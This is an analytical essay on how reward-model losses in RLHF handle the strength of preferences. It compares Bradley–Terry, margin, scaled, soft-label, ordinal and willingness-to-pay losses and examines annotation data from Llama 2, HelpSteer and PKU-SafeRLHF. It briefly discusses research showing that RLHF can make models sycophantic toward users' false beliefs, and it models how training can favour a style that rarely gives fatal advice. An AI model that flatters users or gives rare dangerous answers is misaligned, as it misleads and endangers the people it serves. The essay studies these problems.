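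If annotators answer at random 10% of the time, half of those answers are wrong, so they choose the better option at most 95% of the time. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to such labels cannot learn a gap above log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9. If the random rate is 2%, the cap is log 99 ≈ 4.6, the gap in the earlier example. Every response that attentive annotators would always reject then ends up 4.6 points below A.

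Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by building the errors into the predicted probability:

P = 0.05 + 0.9σ(Δ)

The correction removes the cap but makes large gaps extremely sensitive to the vote share. A share of 94% implies a gap of 4.5, and a share of 94.9% implies 6.8. At 95% or above, no finite gap fits best. With fewer than about 700 annotators per pair, sampling error would be at least as large as the difference between 94% and 94.9%.

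The correction also weakens the effect of surprising labels. If the model has a gap of 10 and an annotator chooses the lower-scoring response, the gradient is almost 1 under the ordinary loss and about 0.0008 under the corrected one. This protects the scores against careless labels, but it discounts the label of a careful annotator who has noticed a danger that the model's scores don't reflect.

### Rare losses and average scores

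Under the ordinary loss, rare but lopsided defeats can lower the average score of a group of responses more than many narrow wins raise it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) compares responses that agree with a user's false belief with responses that correct it. It proves that annotators can prefer the agreeing responses in nearly all comparisons while the fitted model gives those responses a lower average score. This happens if a few of the agreeing responses lose so consistently that their log-odds are very negative.

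The same can happen with repair advice. Suppose the language model can answer briskly or cautiously, and all cautious answers have the same score. Of the brisk answers, 80% are harmless and win 70% of votes against cautious ones, and 20% are dangerous and win 1%. Brisk answers win 56% of votes overall, but their average score is 0.24 lower than that of cautious answers.

The effect fades as the danger becomes rarer. If 1% of brisk answers are dangerous, brisk answers score on average 0.79 higher than cautious ones. For cautious answers to score higher on average, the dangerous answers would need log-odds below −84, or odds of about 10^36 to 1 against them. The proof by Shapira and colleagues assumes unlimited data and allows log-odds of any size. Real datasets contain too few votes to establish odds like these, and random errors would hide them anyway.

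### The expected cost of a rare lethal response

Reinforcement learning maximises the average score, so a rare response counts in proportion to its frequency. Suppose a change in style adds 0.1 to the average score through greater helpfulness but makes the language model write D instead of A 1% of the time. If A scores 4.6 higher than D, this substitution lowers the average by 0.01 × 4.6 = 0.046. The net gain is still 0.054, so training favours the change.

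Annotators would prefer a response that scores 0.1 higher in only 52.5% of votes. The language model thus runs a 1% risk of giving a fatal instruction in exchange for an improvement that annotators can barely detect.

At a gap of 1,000, D would reduce the average score by 10, and training would strongly discourage the change. The break-even gap is the gain divided by the probability of D. For a gain of 0.1, it is 10 if D appears once in 100 responses and 1,000 if it appears once in 10,000. Direct comparisons can barely establish a gap of 10. A gap of 1,000 would correspond to odds of about 10^434 to 1, which no set of human choices could show. Averaging scores treats them as measures of value, although the Bradley–Terry loss fits them to how certain the choices are.

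### Whether a correct order is enough

One defence of saturation is that a pair the model has already learned needs little more training. Roitman describes the shrinking gradient as a form of implicit hard-example mining, since it concentrates training on pairs the model still ranks wrongly or by a small margin. If updates from other pairs later narrow the gap between A and D, the gradient grows again and helps restore the order.

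This is a good defence when only the order matters, as in best-of-N selection. If each of four samples has a 1% chance of being D and the reward model ranks D last, the system returns D only when all four samples are D, which happens once in 100 million prompts. The defence does not carry over to reinforcement learning, where the size of the gap determines the expected penalty.

In *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained networks to plan routes by choosing which customers to visit, or to choose which items to pack. In these problems, a computer can calculate exactly how much better one solution is than another. They point out that ordinary preference training treats a difference of 0.01 and a difference of 10 identically. Giving more weight to pairs with larger differences consistently improved the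 solutions, so the discarded magnitudes contained useful information. Preference labels for language models contain no comparable measure of how large the difference is.

### Raw scores in reinforcement learning

The sigmoid appears only in the reward model's training loss. Reinforcement learning uses the raw score, which does not saturate, so widening a gap from 5 to 10 matters as much as widening it from 0 to 5.

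But the raw gap depends on how the reward model was trained. With 99% agreement it is 4.6. With unanimous votes and the three regularisation strengths above, it is 3.4, 5.2 or 7.2. A 1% chance of D therefore lowers the expected reward by between 0.034 and 0.072, which is less than the 0.1 gain in helpfulness. Rescaling the scores afterwards doesn't help. Christiano and colleagues normalised theirs to a constant standard deviation before training the agent, but this multiplies the reduction from D and the gain in helpfulness by the same factor.

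### Weak drift penalties

With a weak drift penalty, an ordinary reward gap can nearly eliminate the lower-reward response. At the optimum derived earlier, a gap of Δ multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by e^(Δ/β). Suppose the reference model writes D 1% of the time and A otherwise, and A's reward is 4.6 higher than D's. With β = 1, the trained model writes D about once in 10,000 responses. With β = 0.1, the odds of D are lower by a further factor of about 10^18.

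By the same formula, cutting the odds of D by a factor of a million takes a reward gap of 13.8 if β = 1 but only 1.4 if β = 0.1. So the gap does not need to be 1,000 if the language model can suppress D separately from its other responses.

A real language model may be unable to do this, because it may not recognise, while writing, which of its brisk answers contain a fatal instruction. It can then only change how often it uses the brisk style. In the expected-cost example, that style has a net advantage of 0.054, so the optimum raises its odds by a factor of 1.7 with β = 0.1 and by a factor of more than 200 with β = 0.01. Weakening the penalty therefore makes fatal answers more common.

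A weak penalty also amplifies the reward model's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues show that a few overrated responses can reverse the effect of training as optimisation becomes stronger. Suppose every safe response scores 1, while lethal responses score 0 except for 1% of them, which the reward model mistakenly scores at 10. Lethal responses then average 0.1, compared with 1 for safe ones. With β = 10, training lowers the odds of a lethal response by about 8%. With β = 1, it raises them 81-fold, because it favours the overrated responses much more strongly.

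## Mathematical analysis: what rating-based losses change

The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the direction of a preference, so it is the same whether an annotator rates a response "slightly better" or "significantly better". The five losses below also use the strength of the preference. Four use strength ratings, and the fifth uses judgments of which of two preferences is stronger. They change the gradient at large reward gaps or the gap at which the loss is lowest, and the developer still has to choose some of the numbers in each.

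### Margin terms

When Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2, it subtracted a margin term m from the reward gap:

L = −log σ(Δ − m)

dL/dΔ = −σ(m − Δ)

The developer chooses one margin for each rating. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta experimented with margins of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better".

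The margin m shifts the loss curve m points to the right. With a margin of 3, a gap of 5 has the same gradient as a gap of 2 under the ordinary loss, so the gradient's size at 5 rises from 0.0067 to 0.119. At a gap of 10 it is only 0.0009, so the loss still saturates, but at a gap three points larger. If the votes are unanimous, the loss still has no finite optimum. In the earlier calculation for a single gap, the amount of training that widens the gap to 5 under the ordinary loss widens it to about 8 with a margin of 3.

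Disagreement makes the optimum finite. Suppose 99% of annotators prefer A to D, and all of them, including the dissenters, rate their own choice "significantly better". The loss is lowest where

0.99 σ(3 − Δ) = 0.01 σ(3 + Δ)

The solution is a gap of about 7.6, compared with 4.6 under the ordinary loss.

The increase can be smaller than 3 when annotators disagree. If they split evenly, the best gap remains 0. If 60% prefer one response, the best gap rises from 0.4 to 2.3. At a gap of 2.3, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 91% of annotators will prefer that response, although only 60% did. With a margin term, the gap is therefore no longer the log-odds of the choice.

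### The scaled Bradley–Terry loss

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, put the strength rating outside the logarithm, as a weight w:

L = −w log σ(Δ)

dL/dΔ = −w σ(−Δ)

The paper uses weights of 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The paper notes that this weighting can be read as including strongly rated pairs more often in training. A pair with a weight of 3 has the same effect as three copies of that pair.

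Copying every vote leaves the vote shares unchanged, so the optimum for a 99% pair stays at 4.6 if all its annotators give the same rating. If their ratings differ, the best gap is

Δ = log( q w₁ / ((1 − q) w₂) )

where q is the share of annotators in the majority, w₁ is the majority's weight and w₂ is the minority's. With weights between 1 and 3, the ratings can move the optimum by at most log 3 ≈ 1.1. For the 99% pair, a majority weight of 3 and a minority weight of 1 give a gap of 5.7.

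The table compares the size of the gradient for the ordinary loss, a margin of 3 and a weight of 3.

| Gap Δ | Ordinary loss | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.998 | 2.858 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.953 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.807 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.119 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00091 | 0.00014 |

The weight has its largest effect on pairs that the model orders wrongly, while the margin mainly affects pairs that the model orders correctly but by too little. For correctly ordered pairs with large gaps, a margin of 3 multiplies the gradient by e³ ≈ 20, while a weight of 3 multiplies it by 3 at any gap.

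Wang and colleagues consider the weight's emphasis on errors an advantage. For a "much better" pair with a gap of 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. They warn that such a high margin loss on a correct prediction could lead the model away from it. But the margin loss's gradient still widens that pair's gap, so any harm must come from its effect on other pairs through shared parameters. They also expect the scaled loss to be more robust to annotation errors, because annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences, which the scaled loss weights least.

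Scaling can even narrow the score gap between a strongly rated pair. In the earlier example, A and C, C and D, and A and D were compared equally often, and 99% of annotators chose the better response each time. The ordinary loss put D 7.8 points below A, more than the 4.6 points given by the log-odds of the direct votes on A and D. If annotators rate A "much better" than D, but the preferred response only "slightly better" in the other two pairs, the scaled loss puts D only 6.6 points below A, because the extra weight on A and D pulls their gap toward 4.6.

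### Soft labels

A soft label p replaces the annotator's choice with a target probability:

L = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

dL/dΔ = σ(Δ) − p

For a soft label p, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of Δ = log(p / (1 − p)), which is finite for any p below 1, even if every annotator agrees. Afsharrad and colleagues credit the use of ratings as soft labels to Apple's 2024 report on its language models, and give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example labels for four preference strengths. These evenly spaced labels correspond to unevenly spaced reward gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62.

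If the gap is wider than the target, the gradient changes sign and training narrows the gap. At a gap of 5 and a label of 0.95, the gradient is +0.043. Because 0.95 is the strongest of these labels, training limits the gap to 2.94, the same cap found earlier for annotators who answer at random 10% of the time. These soft labels keep the gap from growing endlessly when votes are unanimous, but they restrict severe penalties more than the ordinary loss does.

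Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, compute the label from a numerical difference in quality, d:

p = σ(γd)

The target gap is then exactly γd, where γ is a multiplier the developer chooses. With γ = 0.5, a difference of 9 points on a 10-point scale gives a target of 4.5, and a difference of 3 gives 1.5. Kim and colleagues tuned γ on validation accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it is weak evidence that the gaps are the right size.

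Soft labels can also come from votes. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines the label as an estimate of the true preference probability, such as the share of several sampled votes. If 19 of 20 annotators choose A, then p = 0.95, and the target gap measures how certain the choice is, as under the ordinary loss. A single annotator's rating of "significantly better" can also be converted to 0.95, and training then treats the rating as 95% agreement.

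### Ordinal regression

In ordinal regression, the training algorithm learns thresholds that divide the range of possible gaps into one interval per rating. Statisticians use the method for ordered categories such as mild, moderate and severe. Afsharrad and colleagues apply it to preference ratings because of two problems they see with margins, weights and soft labels. They argue that these methods lack a model of how people assign ratings, and that developers must retune them whenever the rating scale changes.

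With three strengths in each direction and a tie, there are seven intervals and six thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the thresholds must be symmetric around zero if annotators rate a pair the same way regardless of which response comes first. The three positive thresholds, ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃, then determine all six. Suppose, for illustration, that they are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 corresponds to a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 to "slightly better", 1.5 to 3 to "better", and above 3 to "significantly better".

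Annotators are inconsistent, so the model assigns a probability to every rating. For a rating whose interval runs from a to b, the probability and the loss are

P = σ(b − Δ) − σ(a − Δ)

L = −log P

Since the derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), the gradient simplifies to

dL/dΔ = 1 − σ(a − Δ) − σ(b − Δ)

The gradient is zero at the midpoint of the interval, so the loss is lowest at a gap of 1 for a pair that every annotator rates "slightly better" and at 2.25 for a pair they all rate "better". If the model gives a "slightly better" pair a gap of 5, the gradient is +0.96, so training narrows the gap.

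The highest rating has no upper threshold, so its loss is −log σ(Δ − ζ₃), the margin loss with a learned margin. For the 99% pair in which everyone gives the highest rating, a threshold of ζ₃ = 3 leads to the same optimum of 7.6.

This identity also partly justifies the margin loss. Under the ordinal model, σ(Δ − ζₖ) is the probability of a rating at least as strong as level k, so a margin loss with m = ζₖ treats each rating as "at least this much better". Unlike ordinal regression, it doesn't use the information that the annotator did not choose a stronger rating.

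Afsharrad and colleagues also test an all-threshold loss, which adds one term for each threshold:

L = Σ −log σ(±(Δ − ζₗ))

The sign is positive for thresholds that the gap should exceed and negative for those it should stay below. A gap several categories away from its rating is on the wrong side of several thresholds, so its loss is larger than that of a gap only one category away. The formula in the paper places positive ratings one threshold too low, which would give a tie and "slightly better" the same loss, so the signs here follow the paper's probability formula instead.

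### Why ordinal regression needs a penalty

Afsharrad and colleagues prove that neither ordinal loss has a finite optimum if the model can place every training pair's gap inside the interval for its rating. In the proof, they multiply all scores and thresholds by a number greater than 1. Every gap stays in its interval but moves farther from the thresholds, so the probability of the correct rating rises.

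For example, a gap of 1 in the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 has a probability of σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.245 and a loss of 1.41. With c = 10, the gap becomes 10 and the interval becomes 5 to 15, so the probability rises to 0.987 and the loss falls to 0.013. The total loss approaches zero as c grows but never reaches it. The Bradley–Terry loss does the same when the model orders every pair correctly. A pair outside its interval can stop c from growing, because its loss rises roughly in proportion to c.

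To prevent the growth, Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty on the thresholds:

λ Σ ζₗ²

The experiments covered values of the penalty weight λ from 0 to 10. Training was unstable below 0.1, and the best values lay between 0.1 and 5, depending on the model and dataset. Without the penalty, thresholds and scores grew throughout training. With λ = 0.1 or 1, scores on held-out responses settled roughly between −2 and 2. The stronger penalty produced slightly smaller scores, so the choice of λ still affects the size of the gaps between scores.

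Afsharrad and colleagues state that the penalty ensures a finite optimum, but this need not hold for the highest rating. The penalty keeps ζ₃ finite, but −log σ(Δ − ζ₃) keeps falling as the gap Δ widens. If D appears only in pairs where everyone rates the other response "significantly better", a model that can lower D's score independently can keep reducing the loss indefinitely. As with the ordinary loss, the final gap then depends on training length, shared weights or a penalty on the scores themselves.

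### Judgments of which preference is stronger

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, replace ratings with comparisons between two preferences. An annotator sees that A beat B and that C beat D, and judges which preference is stronger. The two pairs may come from different prompts. Let Δₛ be the gap of the stronger preference and Δ_w the gap of the weaker one. The loss is

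L = −log σ(Δₛ − Δ_w)

The training algorithm treats Δ_w as a constant because it could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker pair's ranking. The gradient with respect to Δₛ is −σ(Δ_w − Δₛ), so the weaker gap acts as a margin for the stronger pair. If the weaker gap is 3 and the stronger one is 5, the gradient has magnitude 0.119, the same as with a fixed margin of 3. The weaker gap is a lower bound for the stronger one, and no finite value of Δₛ minimises the loss if the judgments are unanimous.

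A pair receives no direct gradient if annotators never judge it the stronger one. Random pairing also makes strong preferences appear more often on the side whose reward gap training widens. Chittepu and colleagues therefore compare this version of their method to the scaled Bradley–Terry loss.

The idea was tested in DPO, where the score is β times a log-probability ratio. Unlimited margins made the gradients unstable, and the loss could explode. To prevent this, each margin is computed with a slowly updated copy of the language model and clipped to the range from 0 to 10. The developer chooses the upper limit, the copy's update rate and the number of judgments per preference pair, which is two by default.

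### None of the five losses sets a zero point

In all five formulas, the scores appear only as gaps, and the margins, weights, soft labels and thresholds don't depend on the level of the scores. Adding C(x) to the scores of all responses to a prompt x leaves every gap unchanged, so all five losses are shift-invariant, like the Bradley–Terry loss. The shift doesn't affect the penalty on the thresholds either, because the penalty contains no scores.

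The same holds for stronger-preference judgments across prompts. Each prompt's shift cancels within its own gap, Δₛ for the stronger pair and Δ_w for the weaker pair. Comparing the gaps therefore does not constrain the difference between the two shifts, whereas directly comparing responses to different prompts would. The tie interval in ordinal regression also does not mark a boundary of acceptability. It is centred on a gap of zero, so two responses can tie even if both are lethal.

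In Wang and colleagues' best reward model, the level of a score means little after such training. The model started from one trained to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, a scale with a fixed meaning. After training with the scaled loss and weight extrapolation, its scores on a benchmark ranged from about −35 to 5. A response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the preferred or the rejected response in its pair. Wang and colleagues caution that one cannot tell from a score alone whether a response is good.

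One preference option on their annotation form, "Neither response is valid", concerned absolute quality. It was for pairs in which both responses were too bad to compare. They excluded those annotations from training. Annotators also rated each response separately on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, but the scaled loss does not use those ratings.

### The highest category

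All differences above the lower boundary of a rating scale's highest category get the same label. Suppose C would scratch a surface and D could kill someone, but annotators prefer A to C as often as they prefer A to D, and rate A "significantly better" both times. The two pairs then have identical labels. Swapping the scores of C and D would leave the total loss unchanged, so training on these labels does not favor scoring D lower than C.

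The table shows the best gap for both pairs if 99% of annotators choose A and all annotators give their own choice the highest rating.

| Loss | Value for the highest rating | Best gap, A over C | Best gap, A over D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | none | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Margin term | m = 3 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | w = 3 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Soft label | p = 0.95 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Ordinal regression | ζ₃ = 3 | 7.6 | 7.6 |

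The soft-label gap is 2.8 instead of 2.94 because 1% of the labels point the other way.

A larger margin would widen the gap to D, but also the gap to C by the same amount. A margin of 3 is also too small for the earlier example, in which a change of style gained 0.1 but carried a 1% chance of D. With a gap of 7.6, that chance lowers the average score by only 0.076, so training still favours the change if the minor improvement has no margin and remains worth 0.1.

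A developer could add a higher category for pairs in which the rejected response could kill someone, and give it a margin of 1,000. The gradient would then stay close to 1 until the gap approached 1,000, so saturation would no longer prevent a severe penalty. The developer would set the size of the penalty, and the annotator would only have to recognise the danger.

Such a margin makes the gap very sensitive to how many annotators notice the fatal instruction. Suppose those who notice it choose A and use the new category, while the rest choose D and give a rating with no margin. If 49% notice, the gap between A and D that minimises the loss is 3.2. If 51% notice, it is 996.8. The ordinary loss would give gaps of −0.04 and 0.04.

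### Whether stronger-preference judgments escape the limit

An annotator who would rate both pairs "significantly better" can still say that the preference for A over D is stronger than the preference for A over C. The difference between the two gaps is

[r(A) − r(D)] − [r(A) − r(C)] = r(C) − r(D)

In this case the judgment shows only that C is better than D, as an ordinary comparison of the two would have. The update differs slightly, since training changes the scores of A and D instead of C and D.

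Judgments about other pairs can add information about magnitude. If the step from C to D is larger than the step from A to C, then D is more than twice as far below A as C is. In principle, these judgments have no highest category. Suppose C is 1 point below A, and annotators judge each further step to be larger than the whole distance before it. Ten such judgments place the last response more than 1,024 points below A. Ordinary choices could not establish a gap that large, because the odds would be too extreme to observe.

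The chain needs suitable responses at every stage and consistent annotators. The annotators would also have to judge how severe each flaw is rather than how strongly they prefer one response, since a preference can feel strong just because a flaw is irritating or easy to see.

Clipping the margins at 10 removes most of the growth. The margins in the chain are then 1, 2, 4 and 8, followed by six margins of 10, and a model whose steps just matched them would place the last response 76 points below A instead of 1,024. The distance can still grow without limit as the chain gets longer, but each judgment adds a fixed amount instead of doubling it. Because no judgment can impose a margin above 10, two very strong preferences may end up with equal gaps even if annotators consistently rate one as stronger.

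How often the limit matters depends on the scale of the scores. Chittepu and colleagues used β = 0.1. At that value, a DPO gap of 10 means training has changed the odds between two responses by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, so ordinary pairs may rarely have a gap that large.

Their data did not test severity either. They derived most of the judgments from differences between numerical scores that language models had given the responses. Kim and colleagues describe the scores in this dataset, UltraFeedback, as running from 1 to 10, so the rating scale still capped every difference at 9. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 preferences, OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences directly. Neither experiment used human judgments of which preference was stronger.

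## Annotation data: what strength ratings record

A reward model can learn about severity from the losses in the previous section only if the strength ratings measure it. In Meta's data for Llama 2 and two public Nvidia datasets, the ratings mostly record how clearly one response beats the other, usually on criteria such as helpfulness and correctness. Other researchers have labelled severity directly or asked annotators to put a price on the difference between responses.

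### Instructions to annotators

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and rated the strength of their preference on the four-level scale behind Llama 2's margins. Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons under separate guidelines. For the safety comparisons, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe behaviour and picked the safer response. They were therefore judging harm, but the four labels don't describe levels of harm. The lowest label, "negligibly better/unsure", covers both a true near-tie and a large difference that goes unnoticed, which Xing treats as separate cases.

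For Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues published the guidelines. Annotators judged instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity.

| Option | When annotators should choose it |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | The difference is minor or a matter of taste, with no difference in correctness or instruction following |
| Better | One response is clearly better but the other is still appropriate, or one is misleading and the other is wrong |
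| Much better | One response is correct and the other is not, or only one follows all instructions, or they differ greatly in readability and formatting |
| Neither response is valid | Neither response follows the instructions or gives a correct answer |

The four criteria do not include harm. In the guidelines' example of "much better", the user asks for a list marked with lower-case letters, and the worse response uses capitals and gets some facts about respiration wrong. Under these rules, A is "much better" than the lethal response D, because D is incorrect, and also "much better" than a copy of A that ignores a request for a numbered list.

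Annotators explained their choices in writing, and Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the explanations. The model classified 77.5% as discussing helpfulness, 61.4% correctness and 23.6% length. The classification did not cover harm, so it does not show how often annotators considered harm.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the successor dataset, has over 40,000 pairs and uses the same scale. It adds criteria for some subsets, such as well-commented code and replies in the right language. It also excludes tasks with harmful or illegal content, so few of the strong ratings can come from openly harmful responses.

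### How often annotators use each category

In HelpSteer2-Preference, each pair's final rating is the rounded average of three annotators' ratings. About 22% of pairs average to a tie and 33% to "slightly better". The published mean and standard deviation imply that about 28% are "better" and 17% "much better".

These shares depend on which responses the annotators see. At Meta, annotators chose "negligibly better/unsure" more often as Llama 2 improved and the responses grew more alike.

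Strength ratings may also depend on the annotators. In HelpSteer3-Preference, ratings for general, science and code prompts cluster around "better" in each direction, while ratings for multilingual prompts cluster around a tie. Scale AI managed the annotators for the first three groups, and the company Translated managed those for the multilingual prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, were easier. Neither explanation is enough by itself, because Scale AI also annotated HelpSteer2-Preference, whose ratings cluster around a tie, and the code prompts came from the same older collection as the multilingual ones. A developer who gives "better" the same margin in every subset assumes that all these annotators mean the same thing by it.

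### Agreement between annotators

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. Nvidia's researchers used a version that weights disagreements by the square of their size. When two annotators prefer opposite responses, their disagreement counts nine times as much if both chose "much better" as it does if both chose "slightly better".

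The high agreement reported for HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference results partly from discarding disagreement. The raw ratings in HelpSteer2-Preference had a kappa of 0.489, which Wang and colleagues call moderate. They then kept the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs in which those three still differed by more than two points. This raised kappa to 0.843, and removing ties raised it to 0.878. HelpSteer3-Preference reports 0.890 after similar filtering.

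This filtering can discard the rating of the only annotator who noticed a danger. Suppose four people compare C, which might scratch a surface, with D, which contains a fatal instruction. Three overlook the instruction and prefer D, with ratings of 1, 1 and 2. The fourth notices it and rates C "much better" (−3). The procedure keeps 1, 1 and 2, and the final label is that D is slightly better.

### Llama 2's accuracy by rating

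Meta trained one reward model for safety and one for helpfulness. The table shows their ranking accuracy, for which guessing would score 50%.

| Annotator's rating | Safety pairs, safety model | Safety pairs, helpfulness model | Helpfulness pairs, safety model | Helpfulness pairs, helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 89.9% | 64.6% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 73.2% | 57.5% | 67.5% |
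| Slightly better | 65.7% | 63.8% | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 55.3% | 54.5% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 62.8% | 56.2% | 63.2% |

In every column, accuracy falls as the rating gets weaker. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the subjective judgments and subtle details involved in comparing similar responses. They also report that human annotators agree more often on strongly rated pairs. A strong rating thus marks a pair whose winner is easy for both people and models to identify.

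How easy a pair is to rank depends on the criterion as well as on the pair itself. On helpfulness pairs labeled "significantly better", the helpfulness model agreed with the annotators 80.7% of the time and the safety model 64.6%.

Accuracy figures don't measure how much harm a rejected response would cause. A model that orders every pair correctly scores 100% whether the rejected responses are rude or give instructions for building a bomb.

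The figures also imply that at most about 24% of safety pairs can have the top rating, "significantly better". With a larger share, the safety model would average more than 64.5% on safety pairs, even if all the others had the lowest rating.

Meta's annotators also recorded whether each response in a safety pair was safe. In 18% of the pairs, the preferred response was safe and the other unsafe. The best safety model was right on 94.3% of these pairs, the same as its accuracy on "significantly better" pairs. The two groups may overlap heavily. If they do, a strong safety rating would often mean that one response was unsafe, but it would not indicate how unsafe that response was.

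### Pairs with two bad responses

A reward model needs comparisons between failures to learn that one is worse than another. Suppose a fifth response to the repair question names the wrong part and fixes nothing, but does no damage. It is clearly better than D, but neither is correct, so a HelpSteer annotator should choose "Neither response is valid". The guidelines illustrate this option with two wrong answers to a question about the time in Singapore. One is two hours closer to the correct time, but the label does not record which.

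HelpSteer2-Preference excludes these annotations, and HelpSteer3-Preference removes the whole pair if any annotator chose the option. If each of five annotators has a 20% chance of choosing it, the pair is removed 67% of the time. The remaining data may compare the useless response and D only with good ones. A is rated "much better" than either, and because that is the highest category, the ratings do not distinguish the useless response from D.

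Meta kept pairs in which both responses were unsafe, and these made up 35% of its safety comparisons. The best safety model agreed with the annotators on only 59.9% of them. The unsafe responses may have been about equally bad, or the differences may have been hard to see. A label that only separates safe from unsafe cannot distinguish these explanations. Meta discarded pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it assumed that safer responses are also better.

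### Datasets that label severity

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, labelled 265,000 question–answer pairs for harm, and gave each unsafe one a severity level:

- Minor harm has short-term, small effects on individuals, who recover without outside help.
- Moderate harm usually breaks the law. It may harm individuals severely or groups to a limited extent, and requires professional or government intervention.
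- Severe harm often targets groups. It is widespread and long-lasting, and recovery takes national or international resources.

The levels draw on film and video-game ratings, emergency management and the AI company Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk. They depend on how many people are affected and how badly. Response C would be minor, if it is unsafe at all. Following D could kill the reader, but it endangers one person at a time, so it fits the moderate level better than the severe one. A developer who wants to penalise deadly repair advice most heavily would need different definitions.

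Twenty-eight annotators and an AI system produced these labels together. Ji and colleagues say this made the labels more consistent than those in BeaverTails, their earlier dataset, but note that annotators varied in how they assigned harm categories. A classifier trained on the severity labels gives indirect evidence of how learnable the levels are. It was 93% accurate at judging whether an answer was safe and 85% accurate at judging its severity, but it recognised only 47% of the minor cases and 64% of the severe ones, compared with 85% of the moderate ones. These errors could come from the classifier or from inconsistent labels.

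Each severity label describes one answer by itself, so it can be compared across prompts. Ji and colleagues asked a language model to write separate prompts for minor, moderate and severe harm, so much of the variation in severity may lie between prompts, where ordinary comparisons provide no information. The three levels rank severity but don't measure how far apart they are, so the developer must still decide how many minor harms equal one severe harm. The cost model that Ji and colleagues trained for reinforcement learning used only whether each answer was harmful, not its severity level.

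### Willingness to pay

Economists measure the strength of preferences by asking how much people would pay for an improvement. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, apply this approach to language models. They prove that no training method that uses only the winner of each comparison can always find the best available model. In their example, one model avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another has better spelling or style on two others. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but avoiding the medical error is worth 100 and the other improvements are worth 0.2 each.

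Five annotators stated what they would pay to replace one response with the other, for over 25,000 pairs. They did not actually pay. By their own account, naming an amount made each judgment only 6–10% slower than an ordinary comparison. For a stated amount w, the loss is

L = (Δ − w)²

dL/dΔ = 2(Δ − w)

This gradient does not saturate. If w is 100 and the gap is 5, the gradient's size is 190, and it reaches zero only when the gap is 100. With several annotators, the loss is lowest when the gap equals the average of their amounts. Suppose 90 out of 100 annotators overlook the danger in D and would pay 1 to get D instead of C, while the other 10 notice it and would pay 100 to avoid D. The average puts C 9.1 points above D, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss on the same votes puts D 2.2 points above C. A careless or exaggerated answer can move the average just as much. Like the Bradley–Terry loss,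 this loss is shift-invariant because it depends on the scores only through their gap.

People also differ in how freely they would spend, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation. This can distort the scale when extreme cases are rare. Suppose two annotators value ordinary improvements at 1 or 3, equally often, but one of them also sees a single lethal response among 100 pairs and would pay 1,000 to avoid it. That answer raises the annotator's standard deviation from 1 to about 99, so their ratings of ordinary improvements count for about a hundredth as much as the other annotator's. The problem largely disappears if all annotators see the same mix of pairs.

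Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices alone. On held-out pairs, the first model's squared error in predicting the amounts was 55.92% lower than the second's. The amounts therefore contain information that the choices lack, although part of the second model's error may arise because its training data lacked the unit of payment. They also observe that the amounts are more tightly concentrated than a logistic distribution, and count this against the Bradley–Terry model. That evidence is weaker, because Bradley–Terry assumes logistic noise around each pair's gap but allows the gaps to have any distribution.

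Whitfill and Slocum print one randomly chosen pair with a high amount, 6.34, and one with a low amount, 0.13. In the first, the rejected response is a spreadsheet error message instead of an answer. In the second, both responses are accurate, and the preferred one is more formal and informative. The ratio of 49 to 1 is plausible for a useless answer compared with a slightly less polished one, but neither could hurt anyone, so these examples don't show whether the amounts measure severity of harm.

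### Reliability of ratings and comparisons

Many developers prefer comparisons because people use rating scales differently. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) point out that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different evaluators, while a comparison is unambiguous. Comparisons also pick up small differences. HelpSteer2-Preference annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs they had given equal helpfulness scores.

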